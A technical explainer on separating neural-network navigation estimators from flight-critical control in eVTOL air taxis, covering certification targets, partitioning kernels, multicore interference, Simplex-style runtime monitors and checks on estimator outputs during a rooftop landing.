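# Separating learned navigation from flight-critical control in air taxis

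## What is being separated, and why

An air taxi is a small aircraft that carries a few passengers on demand, mostly over short distances in and around a city. Most current designs, known as eVTOLs (electric vertical take-off and landing aircraft), run on batteries and spread their lift over several electric motors. In *Can Urban Air Mobility Become Reality?*, an overview from the German Aerospace Center, Pak, Asmer and colleagues (2023) expect landing sites on the ground and on the roofs of car parks and railway stations, with a pilot on board at first and remote or fully autonomous operation later. Helicopter airlines offered a similar service from the 1950s, flying passengers into several American city centres, but went out of business as subsidies ended, residents protested about noise and several accidents raised doubts about safety.

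Landing on a roof requires knowing the aircraft's position precisely, and satellite navigation is least reliable between tall buildings. A learned estimator can help. It consists of a trained neural network and the processing before and after it, and it outputs position, attitude or another navigation quantity, for example from camera images. But its software can crash, run late or produce a wrong answer. A flight-critical function, such as keeping the aircraft upright, is one whose loss or error could prevent continued safe flight and landing. The engineering problem is to let flight-critical functions benefit from the learned estimator while protecting them from its failures.

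### From sensors to motors

*Belief-Adaptive Online Autonomy for Quadrotor UAV Navigation under GNSS Degradation* (Panda and Guo, 2026) describes a typical control chain for a small four-rotor drone, and an air taxi's is much the same. The chain begins with an inertial measurement unit, which measures acceleration and rotation (200 times a second in the paper's simulation), and a satellite receiver, which supplies position fixes. The navigation filter, in this case an extended Kalman filter, combines the two. It predicts the current position and velocity by projecting the last estimate forward with the inertial data. When a fix arrives, the filter computes the innovation, which is the difference between the fix and the prediction, and moves its estimate by a fraction of that difference. The fraction is larger when the fix's stated uncertainty is smaller relative to the prediction's.

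Guidance turns the planned route into a smooth reference trajectory, with a position, velocity and acceleration for every moment. Flight control then compares this reference with the filter's estimate. In Panda and Guo's controller the commanded acceleration is

a_cmd = a_ref + K_p (p_ref − p̂) + K_d (v_ref − v̂) + K_i ∫ (p_ref − p̂) dt

where p and v stand for position and velocity, the hats mark estimates and the K's are gains. The controller converts this acceleration into a thrust and a tilt, and a faster inner loop sets the torques that hold the tilt. The aircraft's true position appears nowhere in the formula. If the estimate sits three metres east of the truth, the controller steers the aircraft three metres west of where it should be, and the integral term keeps it there.

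A pilot also cannot easily bypass the computers. ANAC's *Safety Objectives for Powered-Lift Certification Level 2* (2025), a policy proposal from Brazil's civil aviation agency, describes several eVTOL designs in which the pilot no longer acts directly on the control surfaces. The aircraft's systems convert the pilot's intention into thrust changes, surface movements and switches between flight modes. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a study for NASA, uses a hypothetical air taxi of this kind as its case. That aircraft has one integrated system for flight and propulsion control and an automatic landing function.

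Collision avoidance runs in parallel with this chain. It tracks other aircraft and obstacles and predicts whether the air taxi's current path will bring it too close to any of them. If so, it advises or commands an escape manoeuvre that takes priority over the planned route.

### Where learned estimators come in

Buildings block some satellite signals and reflect others. A reflected signal travels further than the receiver's calculation assumes, which shifts the computed position. Panda and Guo point out that these errors change abruptly with the geometry of the street, persist from one moment to the next and can come with delays. A conventional filter usually uses a fixed or slowly tuned estimate of satellite error, and averaging does little to reduce an error that keeps the same sign for ten seconds.

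The inertial unit can bridge only a short gap because small sensor biases accumulate. A constant error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration grows to a position error of 2 metres after 20 seconds and 18 metres after a minute. For longer gaps, something else has to supply position, and designers have tried neural networks in several places.

The most direct use is to estimate pose, meaning position and attitude, relative to a pad or runway in view of a camera. A network finds known points in the image, such as the corners of the pad's markings, and a geometric routine calculates the camera's pose from where those points appear. Some networks output the pose directly. Either way, the estimate does not drift, but it is available only while the pad or runway is visible. Visual odometry needs no known landmark. It estimates how far the aircraft has moved between successive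 images, so it works over most textured ground, but its small errors add up much as inertial errors do. A learned estimator can also predict the error in satellite measurements, for instance from signal strength or from each satellite's height above the horizon.

*Machine learning based visual navigation system architecture for AAM operations*, a paper on advanced air mobility (AAM), presents such methods as a way around some limits of traditional navigation, but also as a serious challenge for certification. Panda and Guo are more skeptical. They accept that learned correction of satellite errors works in specific settings, but object to its dependence on training data, its computing load and its sensitivity to conditions outside that data. Their alternative for handling bad satellite data needs no prior training and adjusts during the flight how much weight the filter gives to the satellites.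 They tested it only in simulation, with a deliberately simplified model of reflections. However, giving less weight to a bad satellite fix does not correct it, and close to a roof the camera provides information that the satellites do not.

### A descent to a rooftop

An air taxi with a pilot and four passengers is descending to a pad on the roof of a car park between two office towers, with about three metres to spare on each side of the pad. Four functions matter in this landing.

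- The learned estimator takes images from a downward-looking camera, finds the pad's markings and outputs the aircraft's position relative to the pad, along with an uncertainty.
- The navigation filter combines that output with inertial and satellite data.
- Flight control uses the filter's estimate to hold the aircraft on its descent path, and commands the motors.
- Collision avoidance watches for other aircraft, drones and cranes, and can break off the descent.

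The camera is most useful in the last few tens of metres, where the towers hide much of the sky and there is the least room for error. A wrong answer from the camera also does the most damage there.

### Failure conditions and the safety target

Regulators grade a system by the effects of its failure. *Easy Access Rules for small category VCA* (2024) compiles the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA's) rules for vertical take-off aircraft and the accepted ways of meeting them. It defines a failure condition as an effect on the aircraft, its occupants or third parties to which one or more failures or errors contribute. The severity of the condition determines its highest acceptable probability per flight hour and the development assurance level (DAL), which grades the rigour of the development work from A (strictest) to E. Conditions with no effect on safety fall under level E. The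 scale for air taxis is as follows:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Probability per flight hour | DAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, a little more work for the crew | ≤ 10⁻³ | D |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, distress or possible injuries | ≤ 10⁻⁵ | C |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, possible serious injury to a passenger, no death expected | ≤ 10⁻⁷ | B |
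| Catastrophic | One or more deaths, or no continued safe flight and landing | ≤ 10⁻⁹ | A |

These are the figures for Category Enhanced. EASA's *Special Condition for small-category VTOL-capable aircraft* (2024) requires that category for aircraft that will carry passengers commercially or fly over congested areas, and an air taxi does both. It also requires that no single failure lead to a catastrophic failure condition, so high reliability alone does not make a component compliant.

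The probability and the DAL address different problems. Probabilities suit parts that break or wear out, but a design mistake is present from the first flight and takes effect whenever the conditions that trigger it arise. EASA therefore distinguishes errors from failures and relies on development assurance for errors. Development assurance is planned, systematic work to show with adequate confidence that the developers found and corrected the errors.

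If the learned estimator stops during the rooftop descent, the aircraft can climb away and land elsewhere, with extra workload and some lost margin. That failure would probably be graded minor or major. If the estimator instead reports a position three metres off in the final seconds, without any warning, the aircraft may strike the edge of the roof, which is a catastrophic failure condition. The descent therefore needs integrity above all, which in navigation means the trust that can be placed in an output, including a timely warning when it should not be used. Working out such grades for a whole aircraft is laborious enough that EUROCAE (2026), a European body that writes aviation standards, has published ED-300A, a revised worked example of how to carry aircraft-level failure conditions down to individual systems.

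ANAC explains where the numbers come from. For large airliners, the older guidance starts from one serious accident per million flight hours, attributes a tenth of these to aircraft systems and divides that share among an assumed hundred catastrophic failure conditions, which gives 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each. For an eVTOL with two to six passengers, ANAC started from a fatal accident rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour, kept the other two assumptions and arrived at 10⁻⁸. Assuming a hundred conditions was cautious, since ANAC expects such aircraft to have more than ten but probably fewer than a hundred. These are order-of-magnitude estimates, and Brazil's proposal differs from Europe's rule more because of policy on flying over cities than because of any measurement.

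Flight testing cannot confirm either number. Showing a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion flight hours without an event. A thousand air taxis, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would need 1,500 years to fly that many.

The United States, by contrast, has no standing airworthiness code for powered-lift, the class of aircraft that rise on engine power and cruise on wings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore certifies them as special-class aircraft, as it explained when it published its criteria for Joby Aviation's model (FAA, 2024). The FAA's July 2025 advisory circular, *Type Certification—Powered-lift*, collects standard criteria for battery-powered designs with up to six passengers and a gross weight of up to 12,500 pounds.

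A separate FAA policy, called the safety continuum, sets different safety objectives for different types of aircraft. The FAA's *Draft Policy Statement Regarding Safety Continuum for Powered-Lift* (2024) based them on weight, seats and whether the aircraft carries passengers for hire. For an air taxi with two to six passengers, ANAC read the draft as requiring less than 10⁻⁸ per flight hour and DAL B. The final policy came more than two years later and dropped the for-hire distinction, according to the trade publication The Air Current. Its four levels depend only on seats and weight, and it is closer to the FAA's existing practice for small aeroplanes and helicopters. In ANAC's comparison, that practice is mostly 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁸, depending on weight, with 10⁻⁹ for heavier or twin-turbine helicopters. The draft's 10⁻⁸ is therefore only an order-of-magnitude guide to the American limit now in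 force. A manufacturer that also wants to carry passengers in European cities has to design to 10⁻⁹ anyway.

Aviation International News' *The year in eVTOLs* (2026) reports that, as of 1 December, no eVTOL had earned FAA type certification, the approval of a design. Nobody bought an air taxi ticket during the year, although electric and hybrid aircraft flew cargo routes in about a dozen states under a federal pilot programme. In October, Beta Technologies obtained a special airworthiness certificate for its vertical take-off model, the ALIA 250. General Aviation News' *BETA Technologies Earns Landmark FAA Airworthiness Certification* (2026) reports that the certificate covers flights with prospective customers, which falls well short of type certification. The operating rules are further along. The FAA's *Advanced Air Mobility* page describes as complete the update that lets powered-lift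 aircraft use American airspace.

### Why a neural network fits this scheme badly

Conventional avionics software meets its DAL through a documented process. Developers write requirements, refine them into a design, write code to satisfy the design and test the code against the requirements. A reviewer can then trace a line of code back to the requirement it implements. A neural network's behaviour comes from many numerical weights, often millions, which a training procedure adjusted until the outputs matched a set of examples. No particular weight implements the requirement to find the pad's corners in rain, and a reviewer can't tell from the weights that the developers forgot rain. Developers can still write requirements for the network as a whole and for its training data, and European work on rules for machine learning takes this approach, but reviewers still can't trace how the weights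 implement those requirements.

A network also produces an output for images unlike those it was trained on. If the neighbouring roof has a pad with the same markings, or low sun casts a railing's shadow across the right pad, the network may report a position that is several metres off and attach a small uncertainty to it. The uncertainty estimate comes from the same training, so it is only reliable to the extent that the current image resembles the training images. Engineers call such outputs confidently wrong. They try to limit them by stating an operational design domain, the conditions of light, weather and site in which the learned estimator is meant to work. This helps only if something on the aircraft can detect that the conditions no longer hold, and a list of permitted conditions can't easily account for an unusual shadow on a clear afternoon.

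Running time is another problem, because it varies on common processors even for the many networks that perform the same number of arithmetic operations on every image. Other programs push the network's data out of shared caches and compete for access to memory, graphics processors queue work in an order the developer may not control, and chips slow down when they get hot. Post-processing can also take longer when the image contains more candidate pads. The average running time hardly matters for control. A network that usually takes 40 milliseconds but takes 300 once an hour has to be treated as a 300-millisecond network, provided somebody can establish that 300 is the worst case.

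If the learned estimator's output could cause a catastrophic failure condition with no other safeguard to prevent it, the estimator would need DAL A, and it is hard to see how a present-day network could achieve that by the conventional route. Separation applies the strict assurance to simpler functions around the network, which limit the effects of a bad output. EASA's text leaves some room for this. For Category Basic aircraft with up to six passengers, whose requirements for severe failure conditions are already lighter, EASA does not allow any reduction of the DAL based on system architecture, but the text includes no such restriction for Category Enhanced.

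### Resource faults and data faults

A failing estimator can disrupt other software on the same computer. If the network and flight control share a processor, the network might overwrite flight control's memory, use the processor beyond its allotted time or overload a common data link. These resource faults can make flight control fail even if it never uses the network's output. EASA lists shared resources among the sources of common-cause failure, in which one event or flaw makes two supposedly independent functions fail. The remedy is the partition, a portion of a computer with its own memory, processor time and devices that software in other partitions cannot take or corrupt. Avionics standards such as ARINC 653 and supervising programs called hypervisors provide partitions.

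A data fault travels through the intended connection. The learned estimator runs in its own partition, uses only its own share of time, and sends a correctly formatted message containing the wrong position. Every partition is healthy, and the navigation filter receives the wrong position because it is designed to take the estimator's output.

The uncertainty sent with the message strongly affects how far the filter moves its estimate. Suppose the filter's predicted position across the pad is correct, with a standard deviation of 2 metres, and the network reports a position 3 metres to one side. The filter moves its estimate by the difference between the two positions multiplied by P / (P + R), where P is the variance of the prediction and R the variance of the measurement. If the message gives a standard deviation of 4 metres, the factor is 4 / (4 + 16), or 0.2, and the estimate moves 0.6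 metres. If it gives half a metre, the factor is 4 / (4 + 0.25), about 0.94, and the estimate moves 2.8 metres on a single image. Flight control then moves the aircraft nearly that far the other way, which uses up almost all the room beside the pad.

Delay can cause harm in two ways. A network that runs late and takes processor time from flight control causes a resource fault, which a partition prevents. But a partitioned network may still deliver its position estimate 300 milliseconds late, by which time an aircraft drifting sideways at 3 metres per second has moved 0.9 metres. Panda and Guo's filter handles late satellite fixes by keeping a short history of its own states, applying each fix at the moment it refers to and recalculating forward from there. This method needs correct time stamps, because a wrong one makes the filter treat an old position as a new one.

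Data faults can also affect collision avoidance. It may need the aircraft's own position to judge its distance from the office tower. If it takes that position from the same navigation filter, the error that pushes the aircraft towards the tower also enters the distance calculation. Running collision avoidance in a separate partition, or even on a separate computer, would not change that.

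## Isolating the estimator on the aircraft's computers

Older digital airliners had little need for partitions because each function had its own computer. In this federated architecture, the autopilot and the flight management system exchanged sensor and control data but shared little else, so a crash in one had few ways to affect the other. According to *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a report for NASA and the FAA (Rushby, 1999), the major functions of a large airliner could use up to 50 processors, all of which add weight, draw power and need cooling. Integrated modular avionics replaces many of these computers with a shared one that runs several functions, so it needs partitions to restore the protection that separate hardware provided.

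Rushby's "Gold Standard" for a partitioned system is that it should contain faults as well as an imaginary system in which every partition has its own processor and devices, and every message between partitions travels over its own line. He also gave a version that developers can use directly, which says that software in one partition must behave and perform the same whatever the software in the others does. A developer can then test flight control with the other partitions empty and rely on the results once the others contain software. Because partitions also exchange messages that are meant to have an effect, the rule has to exempt intended messages, including the learned estimator's position reports.

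Partitions make certification easier. Without them, a fault in any program could cause the most critical one to fail, so every program on the computer would need the same DAL as flight control. Partitioning allows the neural network to have a lower level, although the partitioning software itself needs at least the highest level among the programs it separates. A failure of shared hardware, such as the processor, can still stop every program that runs on it, so aircraft carry several copies of their critical computers.

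### Memory, devices and ports

The processor runs a small program, the kernel, in a privileged mode and all other software in a restricted mode. In restricted mode, a hardware circuit called the memory management unit checks every memory access against a table of permitted addresses, which only the kernel can change. If the estimator tries to write into flight control's memory, the circuit blocks the write and hands control to the kernel, which can stop or restart the estimator. When the processor switches partitions, the kernel saves the contents of the processor's registers and later restores them, so that the interrupted software resumes where it stopped.

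The kernel can stay small if each partition contains its own operating system services, such as files and networking. Rushby saw this as an advantage because the partitioning then depends only on the kernel and the hardware. A separation kernel is a kernel that does little besides partitioning. A hypervisor separates whole operating systems, so the estimator can run under Linux, for which developers write most neural-network software, while flight control runs next to it under a small real-time operating system.

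On most processors, software operates a device by reading and writing particular memory addresses, so the same table also protects devices. The estimator's table includes the camera and leaves out the motor controllers. Rushby cites the Clementine spacecraft as a warning. It was lost after a software fault sent garbage over an unprotected data link and a device on the link interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit. If two partitions need the same device, a separate partition should manage it and check their requests. Otherwise, a partition that runs out of time while using the device could leave it locked or half configured.

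Partitions communicate only through ports, one-way channels that the developers define before the flight. In the rooftop descent, the estimator's only outgoing port leads to a runtime monitor, a simpler and more strictly assured function that checks in flight whether the navigation filter may use the estimator's output. The port uses a memory buffer that the estimator can write and the monitor can read. Each pair of partitions needs its own buffer, or one sender could overwrite another's messages. The monitor's developers must assume the buffer can contain anything and change at any moment, so the monitor should copy each message and check the copy. Critical partitions also should not wait for replies. If flight control waited for the estimator, a crashed estimator could stop flight control without accessing its memory.

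ARINC 653 is the usual standard for such systems in civil aviation. It defines a common interface between the operating system and the software in the partitions, including time windows, ports and error handling. A sampling port keeps only the newest message, while a queuing port keeps messages in order until the receiver reads them. A sampling port suits positions, since only the latest one is needed. However, the verification company Rapita Systems quotes a warning in the standard that compliance does not assure robust partitioning, because the document does not define all the hardware and software requirements.

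### A schedule for the descent

Processor time needs separate protection, and the simplest method is a fixed schedule that repeats throughout the flight. Suppose the air taxi runs all its functions on one processor core, and the schedule repeats every 100 milliseconds. In every 20 milliseconds, the monitor gets 2 milliseconds and flight control gets 4, which includes time for the navigation filter. Collision avoidance gets 10 milliseconds once per cycle. Together, these functions take 5 × (2 + 4) + 10 = 40 milliseconds of each cycle, which leaves at most 60 for the learned estimator.

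| Part of the frame (ms) | Monitor | Flight control | Collision avoidance | Learned estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20 | 0–2 | 2–6 | 6–16 | 16–20 |
| 20–40 | 20–22 | 22–26 | – | 26–40 |
| 40–60 | 40–42 | 42–46 | – | 46–60 |
| 60–80 | 60–62 | 62–66 | – | 66–80 |
| 80–100 | 80–82 | 82–86 | – | 86–100 |
| Total | 10 | 20 | 10 | 60 |

The monitor runs just before flight control, so a position it accepts reaches the controller within a few milliseconds. The estimator actually gets a little under 60 milliseconds, because switching between partitions takes time and a careful designer leaves some slack.

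Suppose the camera takes an image at the start of the frame and the network needs 40 milliseconds of processor time to process it. The network gets 4 milliseconds in its first window and 14 in each of the next two. It finishes 8 milliseconds into its fourth window, 74 milliseconds after the image was taken. The monitor reads the result at 80 milliseconds, by which time an aircraft drifting sideways at 3 metres per second has moved 24 centimetres.

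If the network overruns and needs 300 milliseconds, a hardware timer interrupts it at the end of each window and the kernel gives the processor to the next partition, so flight control still starts on time in every row of the table. The estimator has to wait for its next window to continue. At 60 milliseconds per frame it needs five frames, so its position arrives half a second after the image, when the aircraft has drifted 1.5 metres. On its own processor, the network would have finished when the aircraft had drifted only 0.9 metres.

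If the estimator crashes, the kernel stops its partition and can restart it, while the other windows run as scheduled. Restarting Linux and loading a network can easily take longer than the rest of the descent, so the pilot should not count on the estimator being back for that landing. An out-of-bounds write inside the estimator's own partition is harder to catch because the memory management unit allows it. The network may then keep running with damaged weights and send wrong positions on time. Only a check on the positions themselves can detect this error.

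After the estimator crashes, the sampling port still holds its last position, which is correctly formatted and plausible. A monitor that checks only the content would keep accepting that position as the aircraft moved away from it. Each message therefore needs a time stamp showing when the camera took the image, because a stamp showing when the network finished would hide the processing delay.

Rushby describes a refinement by the computer scientist Hermann Kopetz, in which the sender also states until when the value will be accurate enough. If an oil temperature can change by at most 1 per cent of its range per second, and the receiver needs it to within 0.5 per cent, the reading is good for 500 milliseconds. The same reasoning for a position gives

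valid until = time of image + allowed error / highest drift speed

With an allowance of 0.3 metres and a maximum drift speed of 3 metres per second, a position is usable for 100 milliseconds. The result that arrives after 80 milliseconds is therefore within the limit, while the one that arrives after 500 milliseconds is too late. A filter that can apply a late measurement to its past states, like Panda and Guo's, could use a longer limit.

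A fault in the estimator could corrupt the time stamp as well as the position. It is safer for a trusted partition to trigger the camera and record the time of each image, so the estimator only has to return the image's number along with the position.

### What the time windows miss

Some interference remains even on a single core. When flight control's window opens, the cache, a small fast memory for recently used data, is full of the network's data, so flight control runs slowly until it has reloaded its own. The camera may also use direct memory access, which writes images to memory without involving the processor. These writes can slow flight control by competing for memory during its window. They can also bypass the memory management unit, in which case a camera driver with a wrong address could still overwrite flight control's memory.

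Developers can address these problems by adding the worst-case reloading time to flight control's window and delaying the camera's transfers and interrupts until the estimator's window. Many modern chips also have an IOMMU, a unit that restricts which memory addresses a device can reach.

Interference is much harder to control on a multicore processor, because the network can run on one core while flight control runs on another. Rapita Systems points out that ARINC 653 and DO-178C, the main standard for avionics software, both assume single-core processors.

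In *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2018) showed that a program confined to one processor core can still crash an aircraft. They used a small quadcopter with a four-core Raspberry Pi and ran the less trusted software on one core, in a container, a lightweight form of isolation under Linux. When they started a program in the container that did nothing except access a large array in memory, the quadcopter began to drift and soon crashed. When they limited how often that core could access memory, the quadcopter wobbled briefly and recovered.

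That limit counts each processor core's memory accesses, so it does not cover a graphics processor, where most large networks run. *Ripple* (2026) measured how a graphics processor's memory use slows the processor cores' memory access on Nvidia's GB10, a desktop chip where both share one memory. Eight threads on the processor cores could read about 150 gigabytes per second while the graphics processor worked from its own cache, but only about 85 once its data no longer fit there and it used the shared memory. The average access time rose from 126 to 284 nanoseconds. Setting priorities did not change the graphics processor's share of the memory traffic, and lowering its clock speed had too small an effect.

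Such a delay would break the schedule above. Suppose flight control needs 2.5 milliseconds of its 4-millisecond window when nothing else is running, and spends half of that time waiting for memory. If each memory access takes 2.25 times as long, as on the GB10, flight control needs 1.25 + 1.25 × 2.25, or about 4.1 milliseconds, and does not finish in time.

Choosing which processor cores run which tasks helps reduce interference between cores. Nvidia's Jetson Orin NX, a chip for robots and drones, has its cores in two clusters. *HiDVFS* (2026) reserved a core in one cluster for a critical task and ran a heavy load in the other. The task took about 10.1 milliseconds on average and missed no deadlines. High priority alone would not guarantee this, because all the cores in a cluster share one clock, and slowing it to save power slows every task there. The runs were short, with 200 repetitions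 or ten seconds each, and the load used only processor cores.

*Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) also found that on Nvidia's Orin, cores in different clusters interfere with each other far less than cores in the same cluster. Dividing the shared cache among the cores, a standard remedy, worked less well on Orin than on a simpler chip, and some divisions caused a greater slowdown than leaving the cache undivided. Developers therefore have to measure each remedy on the chip they intend to fly.

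If collision avoidance also uses a neural network, that network and the estimator's may compete inside the graphics processor. In *Mosaic* (2026), two programs slowed by factors of 1.3 and 2 when run beside a third that loaded the graphics processor's memory heavily. Total memory traffic predicted the slowdown poorly, so capping it might not protect the more sensitive program.

EASA's *AMC 20-193 Use of multi-core processors* (2022) and the FAA's AC 20-193, *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), set nearly identical objectives for chips that have at least two active cores and run any software at DAL A, B or C. At levels A and B, a developer has to identify the interference channels, the properties of the chip through which one program can disturb another, and verify the remedies. The developer also has to show that the chip can meet the worst-case demand for shared resources with all the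 software running. Neither document covers moving programs between cores in flight, so a developer has to justify that separately.

Both agencies let a developer test and time each program separately after verifying robust partitioning, which means that no partition can corrupt another's memory or exceed its share of resources and time, however busy the other cores are. Otherwise, the developer must test and time any program still exposed to interference alongside the final versions of all the others. This would be a serious burden for a learned estimator, since each retraining could require timing flight control again.

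The objectives do not apply between cores connected only by conventional avionics data buses. This exception can include graphics processors controlled by another core, but it excludes shared memory, so a chip like the GB10 does not seem to qualify. The FAA also suggests a "safety net" outside the chip to detect and handle failures inside it.

### A pendulum and a rover

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety...*, tested a partitioned chip on two physical machines. The chip, an AMD Zynq UltraScale+ with four main processor cores, ran a hypervisor called CLARE that can also divide the cache and reserve memory bandwidth. One of the chip's two domains, the rich domain, ran the neural networks under Linux, and the researchers treated everything in it as untrustworthy. The other, the safe domain, ran a conventional controller and a safety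 monitor, which decided whether the motors received commands from the network or the conventional controller. This is a form of the Simplex architecture, in which a simple, trusted controller takes over from a more capable but less trusted one.

One machine was a Furuta pendulum, a rod that a motorised arm balances upright. Its safe domain had one core and a real-time operating system, and its rich domain had the other three cores. A network with only 769 parameters balanced the rod, sending a new command every 4 milliseconds. Every 2 milliseconds, the monitor checked that the network's messages were fresh and that the conventional controller could still recover the rod from its current state. When a researcher pushed the rod, the network's commands made it less stable, and the monitor switched to the conventional controller. The network took over again once the rod was nearly upright and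 steady.

The researchers timed 10,000 exchanges between the domains, including the network's calculation. The fastest took 0.29 milliseconds and the slowest 3.98, which met the 4-millisecond deadline by 24 microseconds. But 10,000 cycles amount to only 40 seconds of operation, and a longer run could include a slower exchange. In this design a late command should do little harm, because the monitor would detect the missing message and switch.

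The other machine, a small rover with a laser scanner and a camera, drove along a 20-metre corridor. Both domains ran Linux, and the safe one used a stripped-down version without internet access, so this did not test a real-time system. The control cycle was much slower, at 100 milliseconds. A 64-byte message crossed to the other domain and back within 10 microseconds in more than 99 per cent of 10,000 trials. The safe domain's whole cycle, including the wait for the network, met its deadline in all 3,000 measurements.

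The rover's monitor used only the laser scanner and lowered the speed limit in steps, down to a full stop, as an obstacle came closer. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one 100-millisecond cycle. In another run, they doubled the network's speed commands from outside, but the safe domain cut the speed near the walls and the rover reached the end of the corridor without an emergency stop.

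Neither machine was an aircraft, and a rover can stop when something goes wrong. The networks also controlled the motors rather than estimating position, and they were small enough to run on ordinary processor cores. A network that finds a landing pad in camera images would almost certainly need a graphics processor or another accelerator, which the experiments did not include. Nesti and colleagues leave accelerators and a fuller timing analysis to future work.

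They also report that dividing the rover's sensors and connectors between the domains took several attempts and that its safe domain needed two of the four cores.

### A helicopter with a compromised camera partition

The best flight evidence for memory isolation comes from security research. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes a project for the American defence research agency DARPA that used Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly autonomously. Engineers moved the helicopter's mission-computer software onto seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code. A machine-checked proof shows that the kernel's code meets its specification, and further proofs show that a component cannot change data it has no permission to change. The camera software still ran under ordinary Linux, in its own partition. In the article's simplified account of the design, this software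 handled camera-based navigation.

Professional security testers then received full control of the camera partition. This was a harsher test than a crash, because a hostile program can search for gaps that an accidental fault would rarely hit. According to DARPA's *HACMS* case study, the testers could not get out of the partition on the ground or in a later flight with two pilots aboard, who noticed no difference in how the helicopter flew. Before the redesign, testers had reached the flight-control computer.

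DARPA describes the confinement as mathematically guaranteed, but in the article the step from the kernel's proofs to the security of the whole helicopter is an informal argument. The proofs also do not cover timing channels, so they cannot rule out memory delays like those on the GB10. The compromised partition could still send false data, which the mission software had to check.

Flight control ran on a physically separate computer throughout. The flights are therefore evidence that a faulty camera system can be contained within one part of a mission computer, but they did not test flight control on the same chip as the camera software. More recently, Collins Aerospace (2025) reported a first integration of seL4 into its mission software for drones, also with the autopilot on separate hardware, connected over a network.

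### One chip or two computers

Nesti and colleagues argue against separate computers because the extra hardware is poorly suited to vehicles with tight limits on size, weight and power. This is persuasive for a small drone, but less so for an air taxi. A computer for neural networks typically draws tens of watts, while the lift motors draw hundreds of kilowatts in a hover. Flight-control computers are also getting smaller. Honeywell sells a triple-redundant system for air taxis in which each unit is about the size of a paperback, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Building the Brains and Nervous System of Advanced Air Mobility*.

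| | One partitioned chip | Separate computer for the estimator |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | One housing and one set of wiring | Probably a few kilograms more |
| Power | One power supply and cooling system | Tens of watts more |
| Latency | Microseconds for a short message | Usually under a millisecond for a short message |
| Interference | Shared cache and memory, worst with an accelerator | Only through the data link |
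| Common-cause failures | Chip, kernel, power and cooling | Power and cooling, unless these are separate too |
| Safety argument | Kernel at the highest DAL, plus the multicore objectives | Simpler, mostly about the data link |

Latency hardly affects the choice of where to run the estimator. The camera can connect directly to the estimator's computer, so only a short position message has to cross the link to the flight controller. At 3 metres per second, even a full millisecond of delay on that link adds 3 millimetres of drift, compared with the 24 centimetres that built up during the wait for the network's result.

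*AIVIONIC* (Hinz, Parreira and colleagues, 2023) describes a two-processor laboratory demonstrator for spacecraft navigation. The neural network ran on a dedicated vision processor, which sent its results over Ethernet or USB to the computer running the navigation and monitoring software.

A separate computer can still disrupt flight control through the data link. A faulty sender that transmits constantly, known as a "babbling idiot," can crowd out other traffic on a shared bus. Rushby concludes that only an independent component between the sender and the bus can reliably prevent this. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, a flood of messages from the container made the quadcopter fly in widening circles until a check on its attitude cut off the messages and switched to the safety controller. A dedicated line keeps the estimator's messages away from other traffic, but the receiver must still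 limit how many it processes.

For the rooftop descent, running the estimator on a separate computer is the better default. This adds a few kilograms but removes the hardest part of the safety argument, which is accounting for the memory traffic of an accelerator that shares a chip with flight control. The monitor, the navigation filter and flight control can remain in partitions on the flight computer. A single chip would be more attractive if its manufacturer provided a documented and testable way to limit the accelerator's memory traffic.

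## Checking the estimate before it is used

Even a perfect partition will pass on a wrong position if the message is correctly formatted and on time, so the monitor has to evaluate the content. It can check whether the aircraft could physically have reached the position, whether the position agrees with the navigation filter's prediction and the known shape of the pad, and whether the network was trained for the current conditions.

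### The interface contract

An interface contract specifies what every message contains and what the monitor checks before passing it on. For the rooftop descent, it might look like this:

| Field | What the monitor checks | Example of a fault it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | Matches an image that the trusted partition triggered, and is higher than the last one | A crashed estimator's last message, read again |
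| Time stamp | The image is at most 100 milliseconds old | A network that overruns its time |
| Position | Real numbers, within the space from which the pad is in view | Damaged memory |
| Change since the last accepted position | No more than the aircraft could have flown, plus an allowance for noise | A jump to the neighbouring pad |
| Stated uncertainty | Between a fixed minimum and maximum | A standard deviation of zero |
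| Validity flag | Set to "valid" | No pad in the image |

The limit on change follows from the aircraft's speed. With ten positions a second and a maximum sideways speed of 3 metres per second, successive positions can differ by at most 0.3 metres plus noise. The monitor has to allow a larger change after a gap in the messages, so this check is weaker just after an interruption.

The minimum uncertainty limits how far a single message can move the filter's position estimate. Suppose the filter's prediction has a standard deviation of half a metre. If the network outputs a standard deviation of 5 centimetres, the estimate moves 99 per cent of the way to the reported position. With a minimum of half a metre, it moves only halfway.

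The estimator sets its own validity flag, so the flag is a good reason to reject a position marked invalid but little evidence that a position marked valid is correct. The contract must also specify the units, axes and reference point. If the estimator reports the camera's position but the filter expects that of the aircraft's centre, two metres further back, every message will be two metres off and still pass every check in the table.

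These checks are a few comparisons, so developers can assure them to a high level without much difficulty. However, they mostly catch obviously wrong estimates, and an estimated position that drifts three metres to one side over several seconds passes all of them.

### The innovation test

The navigation filter's prediction allows a stricter check. Panda and Guo give the standard formulas, in which the filter calculates the innovation, its expected spread and a single number that relates the two:

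ν = z − Hx̂

S = HPHᵀ + R

q = νᵀS⁻¹ν

Here z is the measurement, x̂ the predicted state and H the matrix that converts a state into the measurement it should produce. P and R are the covariances of the prediction and the measurement. For a single coordinate, q is the squared innovation divided by the sum of the two variances.

If the filter's assumptions hold, q follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the measurement has coordinates. In that case, 99.9 per cent of correct measurements have a q below 10.8 for one coordinate and below 16.3 for three. The monitor uses these values as thresholds and rejects any measurement whose q is higher.

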